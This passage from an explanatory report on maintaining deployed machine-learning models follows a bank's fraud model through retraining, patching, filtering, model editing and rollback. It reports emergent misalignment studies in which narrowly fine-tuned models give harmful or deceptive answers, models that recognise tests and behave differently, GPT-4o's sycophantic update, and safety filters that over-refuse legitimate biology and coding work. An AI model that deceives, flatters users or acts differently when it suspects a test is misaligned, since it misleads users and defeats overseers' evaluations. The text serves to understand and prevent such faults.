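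A stable interface reduces the number of components that a repair can disrupt. For a fraud score, this means keeping the meaning of the number the same, as well as its format. If 0.8 always means that about 80% of such payments are fraudulent, the bank can replace the model without changing every threshold. Wu and colleagues suggest this kind of calibration, but it has limits. In their car example, the new depth estimates had the same format and units as the old ones but were less useful for detecting cars.

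The bank can also freeze a version of an output and let each user move to the new one after testing it, as Sculley and colleagues recommended. The frozen version gradually goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain both, so every old version needs an end date.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long disagreed about how much such precautions can help. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. In these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody expected (*interactive complexity*), and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (*tight coupling*). Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they are inherent in such systems, even if they are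 rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives a more hopeful account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She agrees that an accident can happen when every component works as designed, but she attributes it to a failure to control the interactions between components, which engineers can analyse. Using her method, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, and identify when each action would be dangerous. They then design constraints to prevent those cases.

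At the bank, blocking a card is such an action, and it becomes dangerous when a program applies an old threshold to scores on a new scale. A constraint could require every score to carry a version number, and require the payment to go to the fallback if nobody has tested the blocking program with that version. This would work even if nobody had predicted how the new scores would differ.

The AI research partly supports Perrow. Levy and colleagues counted 30,720 possible configurations of a RAG system with eight adjustable stages, and estimated that testing them all would cost more than $600,000. They could not even reliably measure every interaction between pairs of stages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites evidence that teams of language models tend to do well on work they can divide, but can do worse on sequential or tightly coupled tasks. Leveson's method also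 requires engineers to say what each part should do, which is hard for a trained model because no one wrote its rules.

Even so, engineers can often change the conditions that Perrow described. In the cases above, the researchers found the damage by testing the system as a whole, and in some they also found a fix. But these are only the cases that someone noticed, so we can't tell from them how many interactions remain hidden. The claim that accidents are unavoidable is also hard to test, because a defender of the theory can say that a system without accidents was never complex or tightly coupled enough.

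For the bank, Leveson's approach is the better guide to designing a repair, and Perrow's warning is a reason to leave some slack in case the design is wrong. If a new score can freeze a customer's card, cancel their pending transfers and close their account within a second, one bad repair can do all three before anyone notices. A one-hour delay before the account closes would cause little harm in most cases and would give the named person time to stop the closure.

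## Retraining a model while its service keeps running

Suppose the bank has traced its missed frauds to drift and decides to retrain the model. Customers will keep paying by card in the meantime, so the bank has to update the model's parameters without stopping the service. It can change the running model a little at a time, or train a replacement while the old model runs and then switch to it.

### Online and offline updating

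In *online updating*, a program adjusts the running model's parameters as labelled payments come in. For each small batch, it works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the model's error. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

new *θ* = old *θ* − *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, which lists those effects, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a high learning rate, the model can adapt to a new kind of fraud within hours, but bad data can ruin it just as quickly.

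In *offline updating*, the bank trains a replacement on separate machines, tests it and swaps it in. This is slower, but the bank knows exactly which version it tested. With online updating, a model that passed its tests on Monday has changed slightly by Tuesday. Unless the bank saves copies of earlier versions, it may no longer have the one that blocked a customer's card when she complains.

Software can also run the offline procedure automatically. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains that common tools can start retraining as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. FDA staff do not rule out automatic updates to medical devices, but they consider them more complex and suggest limiting how far an update may go. If an automatic update changes the share of blocked payments by more than a tenth, the bank could hold it back until someone has looked at it.

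Online updating suits tasks where the right answer arrives quickly and nobody has a reason to falsify it, such as forecasting the next hour's electricity demand. In fraud detection, the right answer arrives slowly and some people have a reason to falsify it. In the earlier example of late reports, customers had reported only 10 of 40 missed frauds by the end of the week. If the bank updated the model on that week's payments, it would label the other 30, which the model most needs to learn about, as genuine.

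### Recalibration, fine-tuning and full retraining

The bank also has to decide how much to change. *Recalibration* leaves the model unchanged and corrects the scale of its scores. Suppose 80% of payments with a score of 0.8 used to be fraudulent, and now only 60% are. A score of 0.8 implies odds of 4 to 1, but the true odds are now 1.5 to 1, so the bank converts each score to odds, multiplies by 0.375, and converts the result back to a score. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.6, and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.27. In practice, the bank would estimate the correction from payments across the whole range of scores.

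This recalibration keeps the payments in the same order, so it can't help the model find a fraud it ranks below honest payments. Sometimes the order is still good and only the scale is wrong. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a simulation of a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 5.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 with weekly retraining. A hospital that only ranks patients can tolerate the larger error, but one that adds up the probabilities to forecast how many beds it will need can't. Recalibration might have closed part of the gap with less work than retraining.

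Fine-tuning builds on the existing parameters, whereas *full retraining* starts again, usually on old and new data together. Full retraining costs more, but it avoids carrying over errors accumulated over a series of small updates. Many organisations combine the two, retraining fully every month or year and making smaller updates in between when something is urgent.

| Method | Time | Labelled data | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
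|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Minutes to hours | Hundreds or thousands of recent cases | Scores that are consistently too high or too low | Frauds ranked below honest payments |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | Thousands of recent cases | A new pattern that shows up in the existing inputs | A pattern that the inputs don't show |
| Full retraining | Days to weeks, with testing | The whole training set, old and new | Drift across many kinds of payment | A badly chosen objective, or wrong labels |

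The times and amounts are rough estimates for a small model like the bank's. Training a large language model from scratch can take months, so organisations that adapt one nearly always fine-tune it.

### Losing earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can cause *catastrophic forgetting*. The model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training it for a new task can overwrite what it needed for an old one. If the bank fine-tunes only on last month's streaming frauds, the model may get worse at spotting stolen cards at petrol stations, which hardly appear in the new data.

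Standard tests can miss the loss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven language models further on legal and medical material and compared each with its original version. After legal training, one model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on a test of knowledge and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A bank that tested its chatbot only in English would not notice such a drop until customers who write in other languages complained.

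Training on example answers did the most damage. Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers did less, and could restore some lost abilities if it followed training on example answers. Thede and colleagues found no remedy that worked in every case. Changing the mix of training data had uneven effects, and keeping the model close to its original version also made the retraining less effective.

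*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports less worrying results. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. The paper counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both times will go from right to wrong on about a quarter of them.

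Some of the "forgotten" knowledge may also still be in the model. Models specialised in programming sometimes answered a question about US presidents and then kept going and wrote computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so a new prompt is worth trying before retraining again.

### Training on data that the model has changed

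A model that works well can spoil the training data for the next version. Suppose a hospital model predicts that a patient is likely to die, so her doctors treat her early and she survives. Her record now links dangerous symptoms to a good outcome. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous the symptoms are.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining a model in use in 2023, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. A model predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly clears, so the retrained model raised more false alarms.

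One model can also spoil the data for another. After a model that predicts kidney injury had been in use, a new model that predicts deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that a complication such as kidney injury can lead to death, so a warning that prevents the complication also changes the records on deaths. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

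These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on what the researchers assumed about how doctors respond to warnings and how well treatment works. Other simulations found that retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicted admissions over six years of emergency records. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who went home was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. However, predictions made on past records can't affect treatment, so this design leaves out the feedback that Vaid's team studied. Retraining can correct for changes in the outside world and still do harm when the model itself causes the changes in the data.

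This distortion can make fraud at the bank look more or less common than it is. Recording every blocked payment as fraud overstates it, as the earlier example of feedback showed. But if the bank texts a warning to a customer, who then cancels a payment to a swindler, the attempted fraud is missing from the records.

Vaid's team recommends tracking which patients the predictions affected, and simulating a model's updates at each hospital before using them there. The bank could likewise record what the model did about each payment. It could also let through a small random sample of high-scoring payments to see how many are fraudulent. If 300 payments scored high enough to be blocked and 80 of them were fraudulent, a random 30 would contain about 8 frauds, and the bank could multiply by ten to estimate the total. It would have to pay for those 8 frauds. Limiting the sample to small payments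 would be cheaper, but the bank would learn nothing about large ones. A hospital can't run this kind of test if it means withholding treatment from high-risk patients.

Outsiders can also alter live data on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. It is unclear how much of this behavior Tay learned, since users could also tell it to repeat a phrase.

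Criminals could poison a fraud model's training data with ordinary purchases. Suppose a shop has had 1,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and its criminal owners make another 1,000 small purchases there with their own cards. The shop's fraud rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though every new record is accurate. The bank can make this harder by limiting how much any one shop or customer contributes to the training data.

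### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad example can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. A bank might run a similar risk if it fine-tuned a chatbot on call-centre records in which some staff had misled customers.

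Other training data can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad effect largely disappears if the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. On one account, training treats bad examples as evidence about the sort of author who would write them, and the model then behaves more like that author in general. The paper's experiments give this account some support. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated subjects. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a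 model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

How much a retraining team should worry depends on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated how far the rate had moved from its starting point towards the worst possible value:

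shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 10% of answers to 55% has a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Qwen's shift may be near zero because the fine-tuning method left part of that model's unusual design untouched. Ministral lost some general ability, which may account for part of its large shift.

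Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift when they trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, which is reassuring for a bank with carefully checked training data. The experiment also suggests that the usual tests can miss misalignment. Most studies have measured emergent misalignment with a small set of questions and a single overall rate. After training on a set of misaligned maths answers, the models averaged zero on the usual eight questions, but deception shifted by 0.31. These measurements are limited because other language models judged the answers and the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

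More training may not repair the damage as easily as it first appears to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. A standard test of whether the model refuses harmful requests showed little change. The fault appeared mainly in harmful answers to innocent questions, so the bank would need to test ordinary questions on many subjects.

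### When to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, but retraining more often doesn't always help. In the six-year admissions simulation, retraining every three months did no better than every six (0.892 against 0.893). Another policy is to retrain whenever a drift detector raises an alarm, but the detector doesn't factor in the cost of retraining. Few academics study such questions in medicine, according to *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, which argues that universities reward new models and neglect their upkeep.

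Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the question as one of minimising total cost:

total cost = *c* × *R* + *e* × *N* × (sum of the error rates in each period)

Here *c* is the cost of one retraining, *R* the number of retrainings, *e* the cost of one error and *N* the number of predictions in each period. The cost of retraining should include computing, staff time and the extra risk of releasing a new model. The best schedule depends on the ratio *α* = *c*/(*eN*), which is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

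They prove that the best schedule over *T* periods contains at most *T* − √(*α*/*L*) retrainings, where *L* is the largest possible difference in error rate between a model and one trained a period later. Suppose the bank scores 100,000 payments a month, an average error costs $20 and a retraining costs $100,000. Then *α* is 0.05. If training on data a month newer changes the error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, *L* is 0.0005 and the square root is 10. The bank should therefore retrain at most twice in a year.

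That is only an upper limit, and here the best number of retrainings is zero. Even a new model every month would save at most $1,000 in the first month, $2,000 in the second and so on, or $78,000 over the year, which is less than the cost of one retraining. If fraud changed ten times as fast, the limit would rise to eight and retraining could well save more than it cost.

Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by using a record of past models to forecast how accurate the current and future models will be. With so few past models, these forecasts are uncertain, so they consider a range of possible costs. They retrain if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, which the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time, is lower with retraining than without.

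They compared this method with drift detectors and an earlier cost-based method on five real datasets and two artificial ones. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven, and the earlier method did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. On electricity prices, it averaged 0.1 retrainings when the cost of retraining was high and 2.5 when it was low, while one common drift detector averaged one in both cases. The best number in the low-cost case, given perfect knowledge of the future, would have been 5.6, so the method could be improved. It also needs reliable error rates, which the bank may not have for weeks.

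### Releasing a new version in stages

The bank should set its acceptance criteria before training starts, as in a change control plan. The first test uses a *regression set*, a fixed collection of cases with known answers that every version must pass and the bank never uses for training. The set should include the cases behind every past incident. Suppose a new version handles 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 100 failures a month on 100,000 payments. Independence matters because 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions may provide little more evidence than the 30 questions alone.

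As with any repair, the bank should also count the new errors, meaning cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because there can be many of them even when average accuracy improves. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 90% to 92%. The new version may have corrected 70 old errors and made 50 new ones, which is 5% of all cases. Someone should read through the new errors, since wrongly refusing 50 payments for medicine is worse than refusing 50 for coffee.

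If the bank checks groups of payments separately, it needs enough cases from each group. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases are foreign payments, passing all 60 shows only that the failure rate for foreign payments is probably below 5%. To get the same assurance for foreign payments as for payments in general, the bank would need to test 3,000 of them.

The next step is a *shadow run*, in which the new version scores every live payment but only the old version's scores have any effect. Because both versions score the same payments, even a modest number of frauds can help show which is better. Suppose the new version catches 12 frauds that the old one missed, and misses 4 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new version would happen by chance about one time in 26. A shadow run can't show how customers will react to the new version's decisions,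 or how well investigators and downstream systems will handle its scores.

For that, the bank has to start using the new version, at first for perhaps 1% of customers. Choosing customers at random is better than choosing payments at random, because otherwise the same person might get different treatment from one purchase to the next. If the bank has 200 frauds a week, this group will have about two, which is too few to show much about fraud detection. The bank can still spot crashes, slow responses or a jump in blocked cards. It can then move to 5%, 25% and finally everyone, pausing at each stage for complaints and confirmed frauds to come in. It should keep the old version ready throughout, so that the named person can switch back within minutes.

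### When the tests mislead

These tests are weakest for rare harms. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 cases, the bank would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the failure is serious, such as an agent emptying a customer's account, it makes more sense to remove the permission that would allow it.

A regression set also goes out of date. A set from spring is a poor test of how the model handles a fraud technique that appeared in autumn, and a shadow run in a quiet week is a poor test of how it will handle the days before Christmas. The bank should add recent cases but keep the old ones as a separate group, so that it can still compare versions over time. If the team tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best score, some of that version's advantage will be luck. A second set of cases, which the team uses only for the final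 choice, gives a fairer estimate.

Language models are also harder to test, because a model may pick up from the wording of a prompt that it is in a test, and behave differently in use. Tests can also miss emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some attempts to remove it produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The bank can write some of its tests in the style of the training data, and it can run the new chatbot in shadow on real conversations, which contain no sign of a test. Shadow runs are harder with an agent, because the bank has to replace the real payment system with an imitation, and the agent may be able to tell the difference.

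## Patching around a fault

A patch can limit the damage while a retrained model is being tested. Most patches don't change the model's parameters. *Model editing* changes some of them directly, which stretches the usual meaning of "patch" but still avoids retraining.

### Why a model is harder to patch than ordinary software

Suppose the program that prepares the bank's payment data divides every amount by 100 twice. A programmer can find the line, correct it, and be fairly sure that every payment is now right. A trained model rarely has such a line. A chatbot's answer about refunds, for example, depends on billions of parameters that also produce its other answers.

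Most patches therefore deal with individual examples of a fault and miss its variants. If the chatbot wrongly promises refunds "within 24 hours" and the bank blocks that phrase, the chatbot may still promise the money "by this time tomorrow". The bank can widen the filter to cover any mention of refunds and time, but the filter will then block correct answers too.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this trade-off in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a gap in the safeguards of its new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter by the end of the month. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic sets such filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that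 a variant of a harmful request will get through.

### From removing a permission to changing an instruction

The outermost patch is to *remove a feature or permission*. If the bank's agent refunds everyone without investigating, an administrator can cut off its access to the payment system within minutes. This stops every variant of the fault, whatever the cause, but staff then have to issue justified refunds themselves. The agent's judgement does not improve, which matters if anyone still follows its recommendations.

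*Blocking certain inputs* is narrower, because the model handles all other inputs as before. The bank might apply a fixed rule to merchants whose category data are wrong, or have the chatbot answer any question containing the word "refund" with a link to the policy. Staff can write such a rule in an hour, but a filter that recognises a subject in any wording is itself a trained model and may take weeks to build. Everyone whose input matches loses the use of the model, including customers it would have served correctly.

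*Filtering outputs* means checking each answer before the customer receives it. It takes about as long to set up, but it can let correct answers through, so it usually refuses fewer people. The fault remains, and customers may wait longer for a reply. A filter also needs context. It can't judge an answer such as "Yes, by tomorrow" without the question, so some systems check the two together.

The bank can *change a threshold* in minutes. Suppose 100,000 payments include 200 frauds. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, the bank catches 160 of them and blocks 100 honest payments. With a threshold of 0.6, it catches 176 and blocks 500. The lower threshold stops 16 more frauds but blocks 400 more honest payments, or 25 for each additional fraud stopped. A fraud with a score of 0.1 still gets through. The bank could also add a fixed amount to certain scores, which bankers call an overlay (different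 from NIST's control overlays).

*Sending cases to people* can begin the same day if enough people are available. If the bank sends its investigators 2,500 payments a day and they can review 2,000, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After four days, a new case waits a full day, so a customer at a till is in effect refused.

*Sending cases to another model* avoids the queue. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI sends suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. A customer whose request is harmless then gets a weaker answer instead of none. At first the checks could affect a whole account, but OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. It acknowledges that the system sometimes flags legitimate work but doesn't give a rate.

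*Changing instructions* also takes minutes, although testing should take longer. The Grok incident showed that three lines of instructions can cause a serious fault and that removing them can be the correct repair. More often, a new instruction only makes a fault less frequent, as when OpenAI used one to make GPT-4o less flattering in April 2025 while it prepared a rollback. The model's parameters stay the same, and it may not follow the instruction every time. An instruction can also cause refusals, as when a chatbot told never to give a deadline unless it is certain stops giving deadlines altogether.

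### What current filters cost

Anthropic has published figures for filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use and adds about 1% to computing. Anthropic measured both systems itself, on different traffic, so the refusal rates are only roughly comparable.

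The newer system needs less computation mainly because it works in two stages. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes when processing the conversation. The second is a larger filter that checks only the conversations the probe finds suspicious. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that this takes a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' earlier design, a single filter that examined questions and answers together.

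Google DeepMind had similar results with requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with a language model that checked only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. Existing kinds of probe did badly on long inputs when they had been trained on short ones. A better design helped, but the probes also needed more varied training data. Drift can therefore affect a filter as it can any other trained model, so the bank has to monitor the filter too.

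A low average refusal rate can hide serious problems for one group of users. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 had much broader filters, which covered almost all of biology and sent blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives higher rates from outside testers: about 8% of tasks in one general test set, 35% in a set of long agent tasks, and nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

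The same article shows how much a good fallback can help. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when the testers counted every refusal as a failure.

Users also need to know when a patch has affected their answer. Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company dropped the plan within days, after protests, and instead openly switched those users to Opus 4.8. The bank also has a practical reason to be open, because staff investigating a bad answer may examine the wrong model if the chatbot changes models without recording it.

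### Editing the parameters directly

Model editing is an attempt to correct a single fact inside a language model. The most common approach treats part of the model as a table of facts. A matrix of parameters, *W*, turns a list of numbers representing a subject, the key *k*, into a list representing what the model associates with it, the value *v*. An engineer looks for a small change to *W* that gives a new value for one key and leaves the others alone:

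cost = *λ*₁ × (error on the new facts) + *λ*₂ × (change to the old facts)

A larger *λ*₁ makes the new fact more likely to take effect, and a larger *λ*₂ better protects existing knowledge. The calculation is much quicker than retraining, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents its model usually lacks. An edit doesn't make the model refuse any users, but it can cause wrong answers to other questions.

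These drawbacks can add up, because each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have altered. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one at a time and found that the well-known methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. They also calculated upper limits on how much the parameters can grow. After 10,000 edits, the limit is 10,000 times the limit after one edit if a method ignores earlier edits, and about 10 times if it partly accounts for them. Liu and colleagues' own method calculates each update as if all the edits so far had been made together on the original model, and its limit does not rise.

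The method made the requested change in 91.3% of cases after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. But the change carried over to only 49.0% of rephrased questions, and the model kept its original answers to only 8.8% of unrelated questions. That last figure had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Results on a second dataset were better, at 84.5% for rephrased questions and 37.2% for unrelated ones. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only about two points on the first dataset, so a bank that relied on such a test would miss most of the damage.

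Other new methods delay the collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant patterns in its parameter matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those patterns preserved much of the model's ability through up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, while its own method still performed well at 20,000.

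Models that write computer code seem to be more fragile. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), researchers made a series of edits to teach models about changes in programming tools. Four editing methods left the models unable to solve any test task in most settings, and one edited model just repeated "def", a Python keyword. Models edited with the best method, GRACE, solved 52% to 58% of the tasks. GRACE stores corrections in an added component and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

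A bank would probably make a dozen edits rather than thousands, so collapse is a smaller worry than how the edits affect answers to rephrased and unrelated questions. For a fact such as the refund deadline, correcting the policy document that the chatbot looks up is safer than editing the model. The fraud model has no stored facts of this kind to edit.

### Buying time, or hiding the fault

In 2015, a few months after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and promised to fix the problem. Two former employees later said that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people.

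By 2018, Google had extended the patch to block "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" as well, a spokesperson confirmed in a Wired article kept by the AI Incident Database. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Google said that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

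That is a reasonable argument, because few people need to search for gorillas and even a very rare repeat of the insult would do real harm. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Vicente Ordóñez of Rice University thought Google might by then be able to tell apes from people but be unwilling to risk its reputation. Outsiders couldn't check, because the patch hid any improvement along with the fault. It also did nothing for other products. Years later, according to a person familiar with the incident, Google found during internal testing that its Nest security camera misidentified some Black people as animals, and corrected the error before release.

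Fable 5's biology filter is a better example of buying time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic released the model with a crude filter, then rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. By August, the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's own tests, though it still reroutes professional work in fields such as virology.

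At the bank, a patch can hide a fault that is getting worse. Suppose the fraud model catches 160 of 200 frauds, and a hold on payments above $500 to new merchants catches another 24, so the bank stops 92% in all. Three months later, the model catches only 130 of 200, but the hold catches 54. The total is still 92%, so the dashboard shows no change. If criminals then learn to keep their payments below $500, the rate could fall to 65% within days. The bank can avoid this surprise by recording the model's catch rate separately from the total.

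### Keeping patches under control

Patches that look harmless alone can cause harm together. If ten filters each wrongly block 0.5% of honest customers, independently of one another, together they will block about 4.9% of them. Patches can also conflict. If an instruction requires the chatbot to state the refund deadline in every answer about refunds, and a filter blocks any answer that contains a deadline, customers who ask about refunds will get no answer.

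Old patches can also spoil later repairs, for example if the bank retrains its fraud model but keeps the threshold it lowered for the old version. Each patch therefore needs an owner, an expiry date, a test and a condition for removal. The table gives examples for the bank, which would adjust the periods to the risk.

| Patch | Owner | Expires after | Test | Remove when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loses permission to issue refunds | Head of disputes | 30 days | Compare its recommendations with staff decisions on 300 new cases | It recommends no unjustified refunds |
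| Fixed rule for merchants with wrong categories | Data manager | 7 days | Compare the supplier's data with payment records | The data are correct for a full week |
| Filter on refund deadlines | Chatbot manager | 60 days | Ask refund questions in many wordings with the filter off | The answers are correct without it |
| Blocking threshold lowered to 0.6 | Fraud manager | 14 days | Count frauds caught and honest payments blocked | A retrained model catches as much fraud at 0.8 |
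| Uncertain payments sent to investigators | Head of investigations | 14 days | Compare the new model's decisions with theirs | The new model does about as well |
| Added instruction | Chatbot manager | 90 days, or the next change of model | Run the same questions with and without it | The answers are as good without it |
| Edited fact | Model owner | 90 days, or the next retraining | Ask rephrased and unrelated questions | The chatbot gets the fact from a current document |

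When a patch reaches its expiry date, its owner should have to decide whether to renew it, but the patch should not always switch off automatically. If the agent automatically regained its refund permission after 30 days, the fault could return because the disputes department was too busy that week to renew the patch. The owner should have to give a reason for each renewal, and a second renewal should need approval from someone more senior. Otherwise, renewal may become a habit, and the bank may never pay for the proper repair.

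The bank can often test removing a patch without exposing customers to fraud. If last week's hold stopped 30 confirmed frauds, staff can run those payments through the retrained model and count how many it would have blocked. They should remove one patch at a time and repeat the tests each time, because two patches may be catching the same frauds.

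## Rolling back or suspending a model

If a patch doesn't limit the damage enough, the bank has to stop using the current version of its model. It can go back to an earlier version, or suspend the model and rely on the fallback until it has a version it trusts. Either can take effect within minutes if the bank has stored its versions and tested its fallback. Both can also make the fault worse, so whoever decides needs to know what else switching will change.

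### From the first alarm to the restart

Suppose the bank releases a retrained fraud model to all customers at 6 a.m., skipping the usual staged release because a new fraud is spreading fast. By 9 a.m. the model has blocked 900 cards, when 300 would be normal.

The named person first decides the scope. If all the extra blocks are on foreign payments, the bank could take the model off those and leave it running for the rest, provided engineers have built a switch to do so. Anthropic had no such switch in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar.

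The bank then *switches to the fallback*, which may be the previous version. Redirecting payments away from the faulty model is better than turning off its machines, because it leaves the model and its logs unchanged. The switch affects only new payments. The 600 extra cards stay blocked until someone reviews them, so staff need a list of everything the model decided between 6 and 9 a.m.

*Preserving evidence* means copying the model version, settings, inputs, scores and logs to a place where nobody can alter them. Somebody should also check whether the system deletes any of this automatically. If it erases detailed logs after seven days, an investigation that starts more than a week after the incident won't have the detailed logs from when it happened.

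The bank uses its dependency map to find and notify everyone who depends on the output. The investigators need to know when the scores changed and how to read the new ones, and the call centre needs to know what to tell customers.

Finally, the bank sets the *conditions for restart*, preferably the same day, before anyone has spent a week on a repair and wants to see it released. It might require that staff know the cause of the fault, that the repaired version handles that morning's wrongly blocked payments correctly, and that someone outside the model team agrees to the restart. It should also set a date for reviewing the suspension, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent by default.

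### When going back works

A rollback works if the new version caused the fault and the old one still suits present conditions. The simplest cases involve configuration. In one outage that OpenAI described on its status page, a networking supplier released a faulty configuration that caused errors for some ChatGPT users. Traffic began to recover immediately after the supplier reversed it.

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, took longer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored it for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong.

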